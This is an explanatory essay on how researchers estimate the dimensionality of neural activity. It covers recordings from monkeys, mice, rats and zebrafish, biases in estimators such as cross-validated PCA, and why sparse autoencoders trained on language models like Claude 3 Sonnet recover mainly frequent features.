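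A circuit can fall short of the maximum. The researchers also simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task: the first object, the second object or the type of test. The activity of these simulated neurons had fewer than 8 dimensions in the second delay, because the response to any combination was the sum of the responses to its parts. Many of the real neurons, however, responded to particular combinations. One fired when a certain object came first, and fired more strongly if the recognition test was to follow.

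This is good evidence that the number of conditions, rather than the wiring, limited the dimensionality in this task. The full repertoire of these neurons therefore has at least 24 dimensions. However, the measure counts a direction in full if a weighted sum can use it, no matter how little variance it carries. Suppose the 24 average patterns vary along seven directions with a variance of 1 and 16 directions with a variance of 0.05. With low enough noise, a weighted sum can separate the 24 conditions into any two groups, but the participation ratio is only 8.6.

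The dimensionality also changed while the task stayed the same. On trials in which the monkeys looked at the objects in the wrong order, it fell well below the maximum of 12 for that test. A decoder could still read both objects from the activity as accurately as on correct trials, but the neurons' responses to combinations had weakened. The wiring probably changed little between correct and error trials, so a low value can also reflect the animal's state.

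*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that dimensionality fell as two macaques learned to predict a reward from a combination of colour and shape, even though the task stayed the same. However, the experimenters moved the electrodes between sessions, so they were comparing different samples of neurons.

### Rewarding unfamiliar patterns

A more direct test of a circuit limit is to give the animal a reason to produce neural activity outside its usual patterns. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) did this in *Neural constraints on learning* with a brain-computer interface, which turned neural activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen. Two monkeys used the activity of 85 to 91 units in their motor cortex to steer the cursor to eight targets, while their arms stayed almost still.

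At the start of each day, the researchers fitted a flat ten-dimensional space, which they called the intrinsic manifold, to the units' activity patterns recorded while the monkey controlled or watched the cursor. The interface first reduced the activity to its ten coordinates in this space, then converted those into a cursor velocity. After the monkey had practiced for a few hundred trials, the researchers scrambled one of these two steps.

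If they scrambled the second step, the monkey could regain control by learning where each of its existing activity patterns now moved the cursor. If they scrambled the first step, the monkey had to make the units fire together in new combinations. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together. Scrambling the second step is like reversing a cursor driven by their sum, so the animal only has to learn that more activity now moves the cursor left. Scrambling the first step is like driving the cursor by the difference between the two neurons, which stays at zero until the animal can vary them independently.

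The monkeys had 600 or 400 trials to adapt. They generally regained good control in the 42 sessions in which familiar patterns were enough, but their performance generally stayed poor in the 54 sessions that required new patterns. When the original interface returned, the monkeys were briefly worse at it after the first kind of session, a sign that they had learned the changed interface. They showed no such after-effect following the second kind. Sadtler and colleagues also checked that the two changes were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units.

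Byron Yu, one of the researchers, explained the result to Quanta Magazine (2018) by saying that the demands of tasks inside the intrinsic manifold are consistent with the underlying neural structure. The experiment supports a circuit constraint better than any recording of an ordinary task could, because the monkey would have earned a reward for producing patterns outside the manifold. A monkey that is only reaching for targets may have no use for those patterns.

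The constraint applies to what the monkeys could learn within hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might expand or rotate the manifold. They decline to estimate the "true" dimensionality of motor cortex, because it probably depends on the behaviour and perhaps on the animal's skill. They used ten dimensions in every session for convenience; the best estimate for a single day ranged from 4 to 16.

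The manifold also came from a small sample of behaviour. For one of the monkeys, the researchers calibrated it on 80 trials, ten for each target. Patterns outside the manifold may be common when a monkey climbs or eats. Amematsro and colleagues found more than 75 components in their force-tracking experiment, which suggests that motor cortex can use far more than ten dimensions. The interface experiment therefore shows that existing patterns limit which new ones an animal can quickly produce at will, not that the circuit has only ten dimensions.

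### Recording without a task

Another approach is to compare the same neurons with and without a stimulus. In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera did this in the taste cortex of rats. They recorded 27 groups of three to nine neurons for five seconds after a sweet, salty, sour or bitter liquid reached the tongue, and for five seconds between trials. The participation ratio averaged 2.6 between trials and 2.0 after a taste.

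Dimensionality also rose faster with group size between trials, by about 0.26 per additional neuron compared with 0.13 after a taste. The initial comparison was uneven because each session had 73 to 129 trials of ongoing activity but only 7 to 11 for each taste, and fewer trials give a lower estimate. The difference remained when the researchers matched the number and length of the trials. With so few neurons per group, the absolute values are a poor guide to the whole area, but the low value after a taste cannot be a fixed limit of the wiring if the same neurons exceed it seconds earlier.

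Mazzucato and colleagues explain the drop with a simulated network of 5,000 neurons. Most of its excitatory neurons belong to one of 30 clusters, with stronger connections within clusters than between them. Without a stimulus, changing combinations of clusters switch on and off at random, producing many patterns of activity. A taste mostly activates the clusters that respond to it, which reduces the range of patterns. In samples as small as those from the rats, the simulated activity had an average dimensionality of 2.9 without a stimulus and 2.4 with one.

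The model's wiring also sets a ceiling on its dimensionality. If all neurons have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula of Dahmen and colleagues gives a ceiling of 1/ρ². If the neurons instead form Q equal clusters, and only neurons in the same cluster are correlated, the ceiling rises to Q/ρ². In the simulation, the typical correlation within a cluster was 0.92, so 30 clusters give a ceiling of 30/0.92², or about 35.

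With or without clusters, the ceiling on dimensionality is 1 divided by the average squared correlation over all pairs of neurons. With Q clusters, only about one pair in Q is correlated, so the ceiling is about Q times higher. This comparison holds ρ fixed, so it does not show that clusters raise dimensionality in general.

Mazzucato and colleagues speculate that the dimensionality of ongoing activity might indicate the hardest task a circuit can support, perhaps discriminating between roughly as many conditions as there are clusters. Testing this ceiling directly would require sampling neurons cluster by cluster, which they considered beyond the recording techniques of the time.

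### Up to a million neurons

Recordings of a few neurons cannot show whether the number of dimensions in ongoing activity has an upper limit. Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University recorded up to a million neurons across the cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill or groom. The number of dimensions grew with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. About half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input. Vaziri said nobody yet knows what this activity is for, but suggested it may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation.

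This seems to conflict with the monkey reaching data, whose dimensionality stayed the same when Gao and colleagues removed neurons. The results differ partly because Gao and colleagues averaged over trials. Averaging over 150 trials reduces the variance of a fluctuation that is independent across trials to 1/150 of its original value, while the mouse recordings keep all of it.

Pitkow and Angelaki (2017) restrict their criticism of simple tasks to *mean* activity. In *How the Brain Might Work*, they write that a low-dimensional task confines this mean to a low-dimensional subspace, and that low-dimensional signals in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks.

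Another reason is the length of the recording. The average reach lasted four or five correlation times, while an hour of spontaneous activity with a correlation time of, say, one second would last 3,600 correlation times. The duration would then hardly limit the dimensionality, and there would be no set of conditions to limit it either.

The two results also use different measures. The documentation of *scaling_analysis*, the laboratory's software, describes its measure as "reliable dimensionality", which comes from shared variance component analysis. This method looks for patterns that separate groups of neurons have in common and counts those that stand out from noise, including weak ones. The participation ratio can level off while such a count keeps growing. Suppose that sixteen equal directions carry half of the variance and n weaker ones share the other half equally:

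| Weak directions n | All directions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1,016 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 10,016 | 64 |

Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, imaged the brains of larval zebrafish during hunting and spontaneous behaviour, in roughly 2,000 small regions that each probably contained several neurons. In these recordings, the participation ratio grew with the number of regions sampled but did approach a maximum. So although the mouse result is strong evidence against a circuit that allows only a handful of patterns, it does not imply that the participation ratio would grow without limit.

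### What random wiring can explain

To attribute low dimensionality to special wiring, one also needs to know how many dimensions a circuit without special wiring would have. The random network of Zhao and colleagues provides this comparison. The current h into each neuron follows the equation

hᵢ + dhᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ rⱼ + fᵢ

Here rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, which rises with its current and then saturates. Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The outside input fᵢ is also random but stays constant, and each set of inputs represents one behavioural context. The connections are untrained and contain no clusters. If they are strong enough, the network produces irregular activity by itself.

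Short recordings hide most of the differences between circuits. Zhao and colleagues assume that a typical correlation time is about 100 ms and a typical reach lasts about one second, so one reach gives about ten independent samples of the network's patterns. Ten samples cannot show many more than ten dimensions, whether the network has 100 neurons or a million.

Zhao and colleagues advise caution about the match between their network and the reaching monkeys, because their approximations are least reliable when the outside input is almost strong enough to suppress the irregular activity, and the lowest dimensionalities occur near that point. But their main conclusion, that dimensionality alone cannot identify the wiring, does not depend on a close fit. A longer recording would help, but for a network of 800 neurons it would have to last much longer than 80 seconds under constant input for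 the measured dimensionality to approach its final value, and no reach lasts that long.

Adding contexts is more practical. If an experimenter averages the activity in each context into one pattern, the model predicts the dimensionality of these patterns as

1/D = 1/D∞ + 1/C

C is the number of independent contexts, and D∞ is the dimensionality over an unlimited number of them. The equation has the same form as the one for recording time, with contexts in place of correlation times. For two networks with a D∞ of 20 and 200, it gives

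| Contexts C | D if D∞ = 20 | D if D∞ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 166.7 |

With ten contexts, the two networks differ by less than three dimensions. With 100, one network's dimensionality is close to its maximum while the other's is still growing quickly. If dimensionality rises as fast as the number of contexts, as in the step from 8 to 24 in the memory task, this indicates that the task is still the limit. Flattening early indicates a limit in the circuit, although a random network can have such a limit too.

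Zhao and colleagues compared this prediction with published recordings from prefrontal cortex, in which dimensionality had risen with the number of task blocks. The values were close to those of the random network, so they saw no need for additional structure. The comparison assumes that each of the two unique images in a block counts as one context. The test would be stricter if experimenters could create many independent contexts with inputs of similar strength, for instance by stimulating neurons with light.

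Two of their other tests concern how the activity fluctuates within a context. In the model, as the outside input grows stronger, the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations first rises to about 50 per cent above its value without input, then falls. This rise and fall should be easier to detect than a particular number of dimensions.

The other test compares the directions of the fluctuations in two contexts. The score is 1 when the fluctuations have the same shape and orientation, and falls to a low chance level when the orientations are unrelated. In the model, strong inputs can make the orientations quite different even when the inputs to the two contexts have a correlation of about 0.95, which makes the average patterns very similar. The score depends on correlations between neurons, while the similarity of the average patterns depends mainly on how single neurons respond to input.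 If the orientations in a real brain area stayed aligned under strong input, that would be evidence of organisation that the random network lacks.

Experimenters can also look at all the eigenvalues instead of reducing them to one number. Wang and colleagues compare two example populations with eigenvalues of 7, 7, 1 and 9, 3, 3. Both have a participation ratio of 2.27, but one cloud of activity is nearly a flat disc and the other is stretched along one axis. In the zebrafish, the eigenvalues of a random subset of neurons, plotted by relative rank, nearly matched those of the whole recording. A model reproduced this match by giving neurons positions in an abstract space and making their correlation fall slowly with distance, but a randomly connected network did not.

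How dimensionality grows with sample size can also help distinguish circuits. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* compared simulated networks with and without clusters as the number of neurons and trials increased. Dimensionality scaled differently in the two networks, and recordings from visual cortex fitted the clustered one better.

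## Too few stimuli and too narrow a range of stimuli

Showing a mouse 2,800 photographs instead of 100 usually increases the measured dimensionality, because the larger set samples the same input distribution more thoroughly and so reduces estimation error. Adding photographs to a set of striped patterns also usually increases it, but by changing the input distribution and therefore the true dimensionality that the experimenter is trying to estimate.

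### More stimuli of the same kind

Suppose that natural scenes drive d equal and independent dimensions of a circuit's activity, and that the experimenter can record as many neurons as necessary. With P randomly chosen scenes, the measured participation ratio is approximately

PR = dP / (d + P)

Gao and colleagues' formula for random responses to P separate stimuli has the same form, with the number of neurons in place of d. The table gives the result for scenes that drive 1,000 dimensions of a circuit and for a narrower set of stimuli that drives 50 dimensions of the same circuit.

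| Stimuli P | PR if the stimuli drive 1,000 dimensions | PR if they drive 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 49.8 |

With 100 scenes, the experimenter measures 91 dimensions when the true value is 1,000, and more scenes would correct the error. For the narrower stimuli, the true value is 50. Another million stimuli of the same kind would not raise it, even though the circuit has 950 other dimensions.

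Experimenters can check whether they have too few stimuli by repeating the calculation on random subsets of increasing size. If the result is still rising at the full number of stimuli, the sample is too small. If it has levelled off, the sample is large enough for that distribution, but a wider range of stimuli could still give a higher value. With very small samples, such as ten stimuli, narrow and wide sets give almost the same value.

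Recording few neurons has the same effect as showing few stimuli. For Q recorded neurons, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives the approximation

1/PR = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/d

where d now stands for the true participation ratio, even if the dimensions are unequal. With 10,000 scenes and a d of 1,000, a recording of 100 neurons gives a participation ratio of only 90. The approximation assumes that P, Q and d are large, and that the overall strength of the response is similar from stimulus to stimulus and from neuron to neuron.

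### Estimators that correct for the sample

The error comes from comparing stimuli with themselves. The participation ratio can also be computed from a matrix of similarities between stimuli, with the sum of the squared entries as the denominator. If the scenes drive 1,000 dimensions equally, the squared similarity between two different scenes averages 1/1,000. With 100 scenes, the 100 diagonal entries are each 1 and add 100 to the denominator, while the other 9,900 entries together add 9.9. The participation ratio is therefore 100²/109.9, or about 91.

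Over the whole distribution of scenes, the diagonal would be a negligible part of the matrix. Excluding it from the denominator gives an average squared similarity of 1/1,000, and therefore the correct 1,000 dimensions. The estimator in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* applies this idea to neurons as well, averaging only over products in which no stimulus and no neuron occurs twice. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

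Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. Suppose a signal varies along ten directions with a variance of 1 each, and noise adds a variance of 0.05 in every direction of a 1,000-dimensional space. The participation ratio rises from 10 to 267 because the many weak noise directions together carry most of the variance.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases in transformers. It averages a token's representation over a sample of contexts, and this average is noisy because the representation changes with the context. Better models adjust a token's representation to its context more, so their averages are noisier and the inflation is larger. Comparing the uncorrected participation ratios of two models can therefore be misleading. Splitting the contexts into two halves and calculating the covariance between them corrects for the noise, which is unrelated across the halves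 and so cancels on average.

Neuroscientists can do the same by showing each stimulus twice. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* uses the two showings to correct for both noise and small samples. On simulated data with 50 true dimensions, its estimator came close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the uncorrected value would be about 29 even without noise, according to the approximation above. In recordings from the visual areas of mice, macaques and humans, discarding stimuli or neurons changed the uncorrected value but had little effect on the corrected one. The true value in these recordings is unknown, so this test doesn't show that the corrected value is accurate.

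The same researchers tested the estimator on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. All 4,096 units in each layer can be observed, so the estimator only had to correct for the limited number of sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, an uncorrected participation ratio cannot exceed 47. The uncorrected ratio still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it missed finer differences between layers that were visible in the corrected values. Even the corrected values describe only sentences like those in the sample, which came from a collection for testing translation, so they don't indicate the model's dimensionality on other text such as computer code.

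This kind of correction works because the participation ratio depends only on how similar stimuli are on average, and a modest sample is enough to estimate that. The correction does not identify the missing directions, and it cannot recover the number of weak ones.

### Ten thousand neurons and 2,800 photographs

The best-known measurement with a broad set of stimuli is from mouse visual cortex. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons while awake mice looked at about 2,800 natural images. The variance along the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the second component had about half the variance of the first and the hundredth about a hundredth, with no sudden drop to zero.

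Natural images have a power-law structure because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but this does not fully explain the power law in the neurons. The neural pattern persisted when Stringer and colleagues removed these correlations between pixels, and according to the Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest*, it also held for white noise.

A 1/n spectrum gives very different dimensionalities depending on the measure. With 10,000 components, the participation ratio is 58. It takes 75 components to explain half the variance and about 870 to explain three quarters.

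Stringer and colleagues proposed an explanation for the slope. They proved that if the variances fell any more slowly, tiny changes in an image could dominate the population's activity. In general, if the nth variance is proportional to 1/n^α, a smooth response to stimuli that vary along d dimensions requires

α > 1 + 2/d

The reason, in outline, is that later components respond to finer differences between stimuli. For stimuli that vary along a single angle θ, the components are patterns such as cos θ, cos 2θ and cos 3θ, each changing faster with the angle than the last. With d stimulus dimensions, making the patterns twice as fine along every dimension takes 2^d times as many components, so the fineness of the nth component grows only as n^(1/d). A small change in the stimulus shifts a component in proportion to its fineness, so the nth component's variance, 1/n^α, is multiplied by n^(2/d)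 in its contribution to the overall shift. The response is smooth only if these contributions, 1/n^(α − 2/d), have a finite sum, which requires α − 2/d > 1.

| Stimulus dimensions d | Limit on the exponent, 1 + 2/d | PR of a power law at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 16 |

The last column assumes the whole spectrum follows the power law. The theorem restricts only the far end of the spectrum, so a population whose first few components have similar variances could have a higher participation ratio and still respond smoothly.

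For natural images, d is so large that the limit is close to 1, and the measured exponent was also close to 1. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the visual cortex represents images in about as many dimensions as smoothness allows. When they showed the mice images that varied along fewer dimensions, the variances fell more steeply, as predicted. This is direct evidence that the input distribution affects the measured dimensionality, since the brain area and the method of analysis were the same.

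### How the slope was estimated

Stringer and colleagues used cross-validated PCA to separate responses to the images from noise, which required showing each image twice. The method finds the principal components of the responses to the first showing, then measures how strongly the responses to the two showings vary together along each component. Noise differs between showings, so the variation shared by both sets of responses should reflect the images.

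*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that this method is biased. Noise cancels when the method measures variance along a component, but it has already affected which components are used. For example, if the signal has a variance of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, and strong noise lies along the diagonal between them, PCA finds components close to the two diagonals, and the signal has a variance of about 2 along each. The method therefore reports about 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, which makes the spectrum look flatter than it is and raises the participation ratio from 1.6 to about 2. More images would not remove the bias, because the components converge on those of signal and noise combined.

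In simulations matched to the mouse recordings, cross-validated PCA underestimated the exponent even when signal and noise had the same principal directions, and the error was larger when the directions were unrelated. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* describes the same flaw and presents another method for separating signal from noise.

Pospisil and Pillow's alternative avoids choosing components by estimating the moments of the spectrum, which are the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on. The method calculates these from similarities between different images. The average squared similarity between two images gives the second moment. For the third, the method takes three images, A, B and C, and multiplies the similarities of A with B, B with C, and C with A. Each image occurs twice in the product, and the method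 uses its response from a different showing each time, so the noise cancels. Pospisil and Pillow prove that these estimates are unbiased whatever the distribution of the data.

The first two moments are enough to calculate the participation ratio, which equals the number of eigenvalues times the square of the first moment, divided by the second moment. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 have a first moment (their average) of 2 and a second moment (the average of their squares) of 6, which gives 3 × 2²/6 = 2, as before. Recovering the whole spectrum from a few moments requires assuming a shape for it. Pospisil and Pillow tried several shapes and kept the one whose moments best matched the estimates, giving less weight to the less reliable estimates.

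A single power law did not fit any of the seven recordings well, but a broken power law fit them well, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten or so components and about 1.2 for the rest. Cross-validated PCA had given an exponent of about 1.0. The next table compares the two spectra for 10,000 components, using these rounded exponents and a break at the tenth component.

| | 1/n law | Broken power law |
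|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first component | 10% | 6% |
| Variance in the first 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Variance in the first 100 | 53% | 64% |
| Variance in the first 1,000 | 76% | 86% |
| Participation ratio | 58 | 78 |
| Components for 75% of the variance | about 870 | about 275 |

Pospisil and Pillow emphasise that about ten components dominate and explain some 30 per cent of the variance. The first ten components would explain the same share under a 1/n law. But the ten that Pospisil and Pillow describe have more equal variances than under that law, which raises the participation ratio, and the remaining variance is concentrated in fewer components, which lowers the number needed to reach 75 per cent.

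Pospisil and Pillow fitted each recording separately and found larger differences in the participation ratio, which was on average 1.68 times what a 1/n law predicts. But the number of components needed to explain 75 per cent of the variance fell from 902 to 357. Their preprint therefore called the dimensionality "much higher than previously thought" by the first measure and lower by the second. The abstract of the version published in PNAS, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), mentions only a "substantially lower-dimensional representation". Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the participation ratio fell.

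### What remains of the 1/n law

In the reanalysis, the slope no longer closely matches the smoothness limit. An exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a smooth response, but it would be at the limit only for stimuli that vary along ten dimensions (1 + 2/10 = 1.2), and photographs vary along many more. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in both the images and the neurons, rather than smoothness, may explain the slope.

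The responses are still high-dimensional, since explaining three quarters of their variance takes hundreds of components, far more than the handful usually found in experiments with simple tasks. Pospisil and Pillow's reanalysis also doesn't refute the steeper fall for simpler stimuli, because it covered only the responses to natural images. But the original exponents for simpler stimuli came from the same biased method, whose error varies with the noise, so their exact values are uncertain.

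Researchers still disagree about the shape of the spectrum. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, a conference abstract, used a different estimator and found a power law across more than 1,000 dimensions in single neurons of mice and brain scans of humans. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in macaques. That result is weak evidence for the 1/n law because it came from cross-validated PCA and only 166 neurons.

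*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* criticises earlier corrections, including Pospisil and Pillow's, for relying on strong assumptions about the data and for correcting for the number of stimuli but not the number of neurons. The first criticism applies more to the assumed shape of the spectrum than to the moment estimates, which don't require that assumption. The second matters little here, because with 10,000 neurons and a participation ratio near 100, correcting for unrecorded neurons would change the result by about 1 per cent.

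Estimators can also make a spectrum look too steep. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, studied neural activity in mice in complete darkness. Earlier work had found exponents of 1 to 1.2 with shared variance component analysis, the method behind the million-neuron result. This method overestimated the exponent in simulations. With a new version, Pachitariu and colleagues found exponents of 0.7 to 0.85 in the cortex and across the brain. Some of the change may come from differences in the recordings, because the new study also used a faster fluorescent sensor and shorter time bins.

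Such differences in the exponent greatly change the dimensionality. For 10,000 components, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.75 raises the participation ratio from 58 to about 516. Pachitariu and colleagues calculated that explaining half of the variance takes about 1,500 dimensions when the exponent is 2/3 and three when it is 4/3.

### Thirty-two images and a wider range

The mouse data also include sessions with only 32 natural images or 32 gratings, which are patterns of stripes. For one mouse shown 2,800 images, *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports a participation ratio of about 140, and about 1,200 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance. If 140 is the true value for natural images, the approximation for finite samples predicts a measured value of 132 with 2,800 images and 10,000 neurons, so a sample of this size lowers the participation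 ratio only slightly. With 32 images, the same approximation predicts a measured value of only 26.

The original analysis found about 30 linear dimensions for both the 32 natural images and the 32 gratings. For the natural images, most of the shortfall is estimation error that more photographs would remove. Gratings that differ only in their angle vary along one dimension, so under the smoothness limit, further gratings should add very little variance in new directions. The two sets give similar numbers for the same reason as the ten stimuli in the first table.

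The high value for 2,800 images could have come from a strongly curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions. To check this, the same study estimated the intrinsic dimensionality by comparing the distances between responses with those expected for points spread evenly in every direction. The best estimates from two repetitions were 215 and 189, and the analysis detected no significant curvature. A common method based on each point's two nearest neighbours gave about 55 and 30. That method needs a sample that grows exponentially with the dimensionality and is known to underestimate values above about 20, so small samples can also distort estimates of intrinsic dimensionality.

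The range of a stimulus set can be hard to judge by eye. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* compared three films by applying PCA to their pixels. Explaining 90 per cent of the variance took 24 dimensions for a film of gratings, 64 for one of natural scenes and 459 for white noise. In the natural film, a few dimensions explained much of the variance because the overall brightness changed as the camera zoomed and panned. A longer film of the same kind would add frames without adding much variety. But variety in the pixels is only a rough guide to what a brain area can distinguish, and some of the variety in white noise may be too fine for the neurons to resolve.

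If the experimenter knows how the sampled stimuli differ from those of interest, reweighting can correct for the difference. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* weights each stimulus by its frequency in the intended distribution divided by its frequency in the sample. Suppose night scenes make up 1 per cent of the photographs but half of what the animal normally sees. Each night scene then receives a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and every other photograph a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. In a set of 2,800 photographs, half of the total weight would rest on 28 night scenes, so the estimate would be much less certain. If the set contained no night scenes, reweighting could not correct for their absence, and the experimenter would have to add some and record the animal's responses to them.

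## Why a sparse dictionary finds the features common in its training text

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) averages reconstruction error over all tokens, so it weights each feature in proportion to how often the feature occurs. As a result, an SAE trained on text that rarely mentions a concept often has no latent for that concept. A researcher can't reweight a missing latent afterwards, whereas an experimenter who showed a mouse very few night scenes can still give those scenes more weight.

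### The cost of leaving a feature out

Suppose that a feature has a direction nearly at right angles to those of the other features. It is present on a fraction p of the tokens, and there it adds a component of length a to the model's activation. If no latent represents the feature, the reconstruction misses this component, and the squared error on those tokens rises by a². Averaged over all tokens, this costs

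cost of omission = p × a²

A latent for the feature removes most of this cost but adds to the sparsity penalty. With the classic penalty, α times the latent's value, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is a − α/2, slightly below the true size. The net saving is then

saving = p × (a − α/2)²

A feature smaller than α/2 never gets a latent, however common it is. Among features of equal size, the penalty shrinks the reduction in loss from representing each one by the same proportion, so their ranking depends only on frequency.

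If the model has more features than the dictionary has latents, the loss is lowest when the features that reduce it most get one latent each. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that when all features are the same size, the best dictionary of N latents contains exactly the N most frequent features.

Suppose, for illustration, that all features have the same size and that the feature at rank r is present on 0.1/r of the tokens. The most common feature is present on one token in 10, the next on one in 20, and so on. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has room for features down to a frequency of 0.1/32,768, or about three per million tokens. A concept at rank one million occurs once in ten million tokens. To be included, it would have to be 1,000,000/32,768 ≈ 31 times more frequent, or its component would have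 to be about 5.5 times longer.

The researcher can make the concept more frequent in the training data without changing the model. If some specialised text mentions the concept once every 100 tokens, that text only has to make up about 0.03 per cent of the training data for the dictionary to learn it. The dictionary would still have 32,768 latents, so the concept would displace the feature previously at rank 32,768.

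A dictionary can score well on reconstruction and still lack most of the model's features. If the model has a million features with these frequencies, the dictionary contains about 3 per cent of them, but these account for 76 per cent of the total of p × a² because they occur so much more often than the rest.

### Concept frequency and width in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found this pattern in a commercial language model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged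 whether any explanation specifically named the concept.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not. In all four categories, wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. The widest dictionary had about 12 million latents in use, so that frequency was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion latents in use.

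Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item is roughly 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Under that law, the frequency of the rarest feature that fits in a dictionary is inversely proportional to the dictionary's width, as it was here. They also point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so finding ten times as many features would take about a hundred times as much computation.

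Rare concepts might lack latents because the model itself represents them weakly or not at all. This is unlikely for the London boroughs, because Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many. Even so, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the widest dictionary. The explanation remains possible for the other concepts. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The model may have learned a smaller component a for such concepts, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of a small p.

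A combination of latents may still identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

### Features that occur together

The formula p × a² assumes that features occur independently. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when they do not, using two features at right angles and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature was present in 25 per cent of the inputs. When the second was independently present in 20 per cent, the latent matched the first feature alone, as the formula predicts. When the second occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the inputs that contained the first, the latent also included the second feature, at about a quarter of the strength of the first.

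The latent mixes the two features because doing so lowers the error. Both features are present on 5 per cent of the inputs, and the first alone on 20 per cent. Ignoring the sparsity penalty and the decoder's constant term, a latent for the first feature alone reduces the error by 0.25, and the best mixture reduces it by 0.262. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. When they merely tended to occur together, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing.

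Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued the training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions. A large shift suggests that the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones took over. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and was still present at 65,536. In a narrow dictionary, the training text therefore affects both which features get a latent and what each latent contains.

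### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain conditions, a dictionary contains some of the model's own features, even if its latents can also be mixtures that depend on the text. Their "recovery principle" is that a dictionary recovers the features most common in its training text, and wider dictionaries also recover the next most common ones.

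They assume that the model has a fixed set of "atomic" features and that each activation is a sum of K of them. The sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common is the tail mass, T(m). A dictionary of width m is certain to recover a feature of frequency p if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the width or on the total number of features. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on nearly the same inputs.

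A dictionary that contains exactly the m most common features makes errors only on inputs with some other feature, so its average error is at most K × T(m), where T(m) is the tail mass. Any dictionary that comes close to the lowest possible loss must therefore have an average error of about this size or less. Failing to recover a feature causes errors on inputs that contain it, which adds an average error proportional to the feature's frequency p. If p is much larger than T(m), this error would be too large for a dictionary with near-minimal loss, so such a dictionary must have recovered the feature.

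It is harder to prove that accurate reconstruction requires a latent for the feature itself, because the SAE could use different latents for different inputs. Peng and colleagues show that if a dictionary accurately reconstructs the inputs containing a given set of K features, a single set of K latents must span almost the same space as those features. Each feature belongs to many such sets. If these sets share only that feature, the matching sets of latents share exactly one latent, which represents the feature. The researchers also checked the results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

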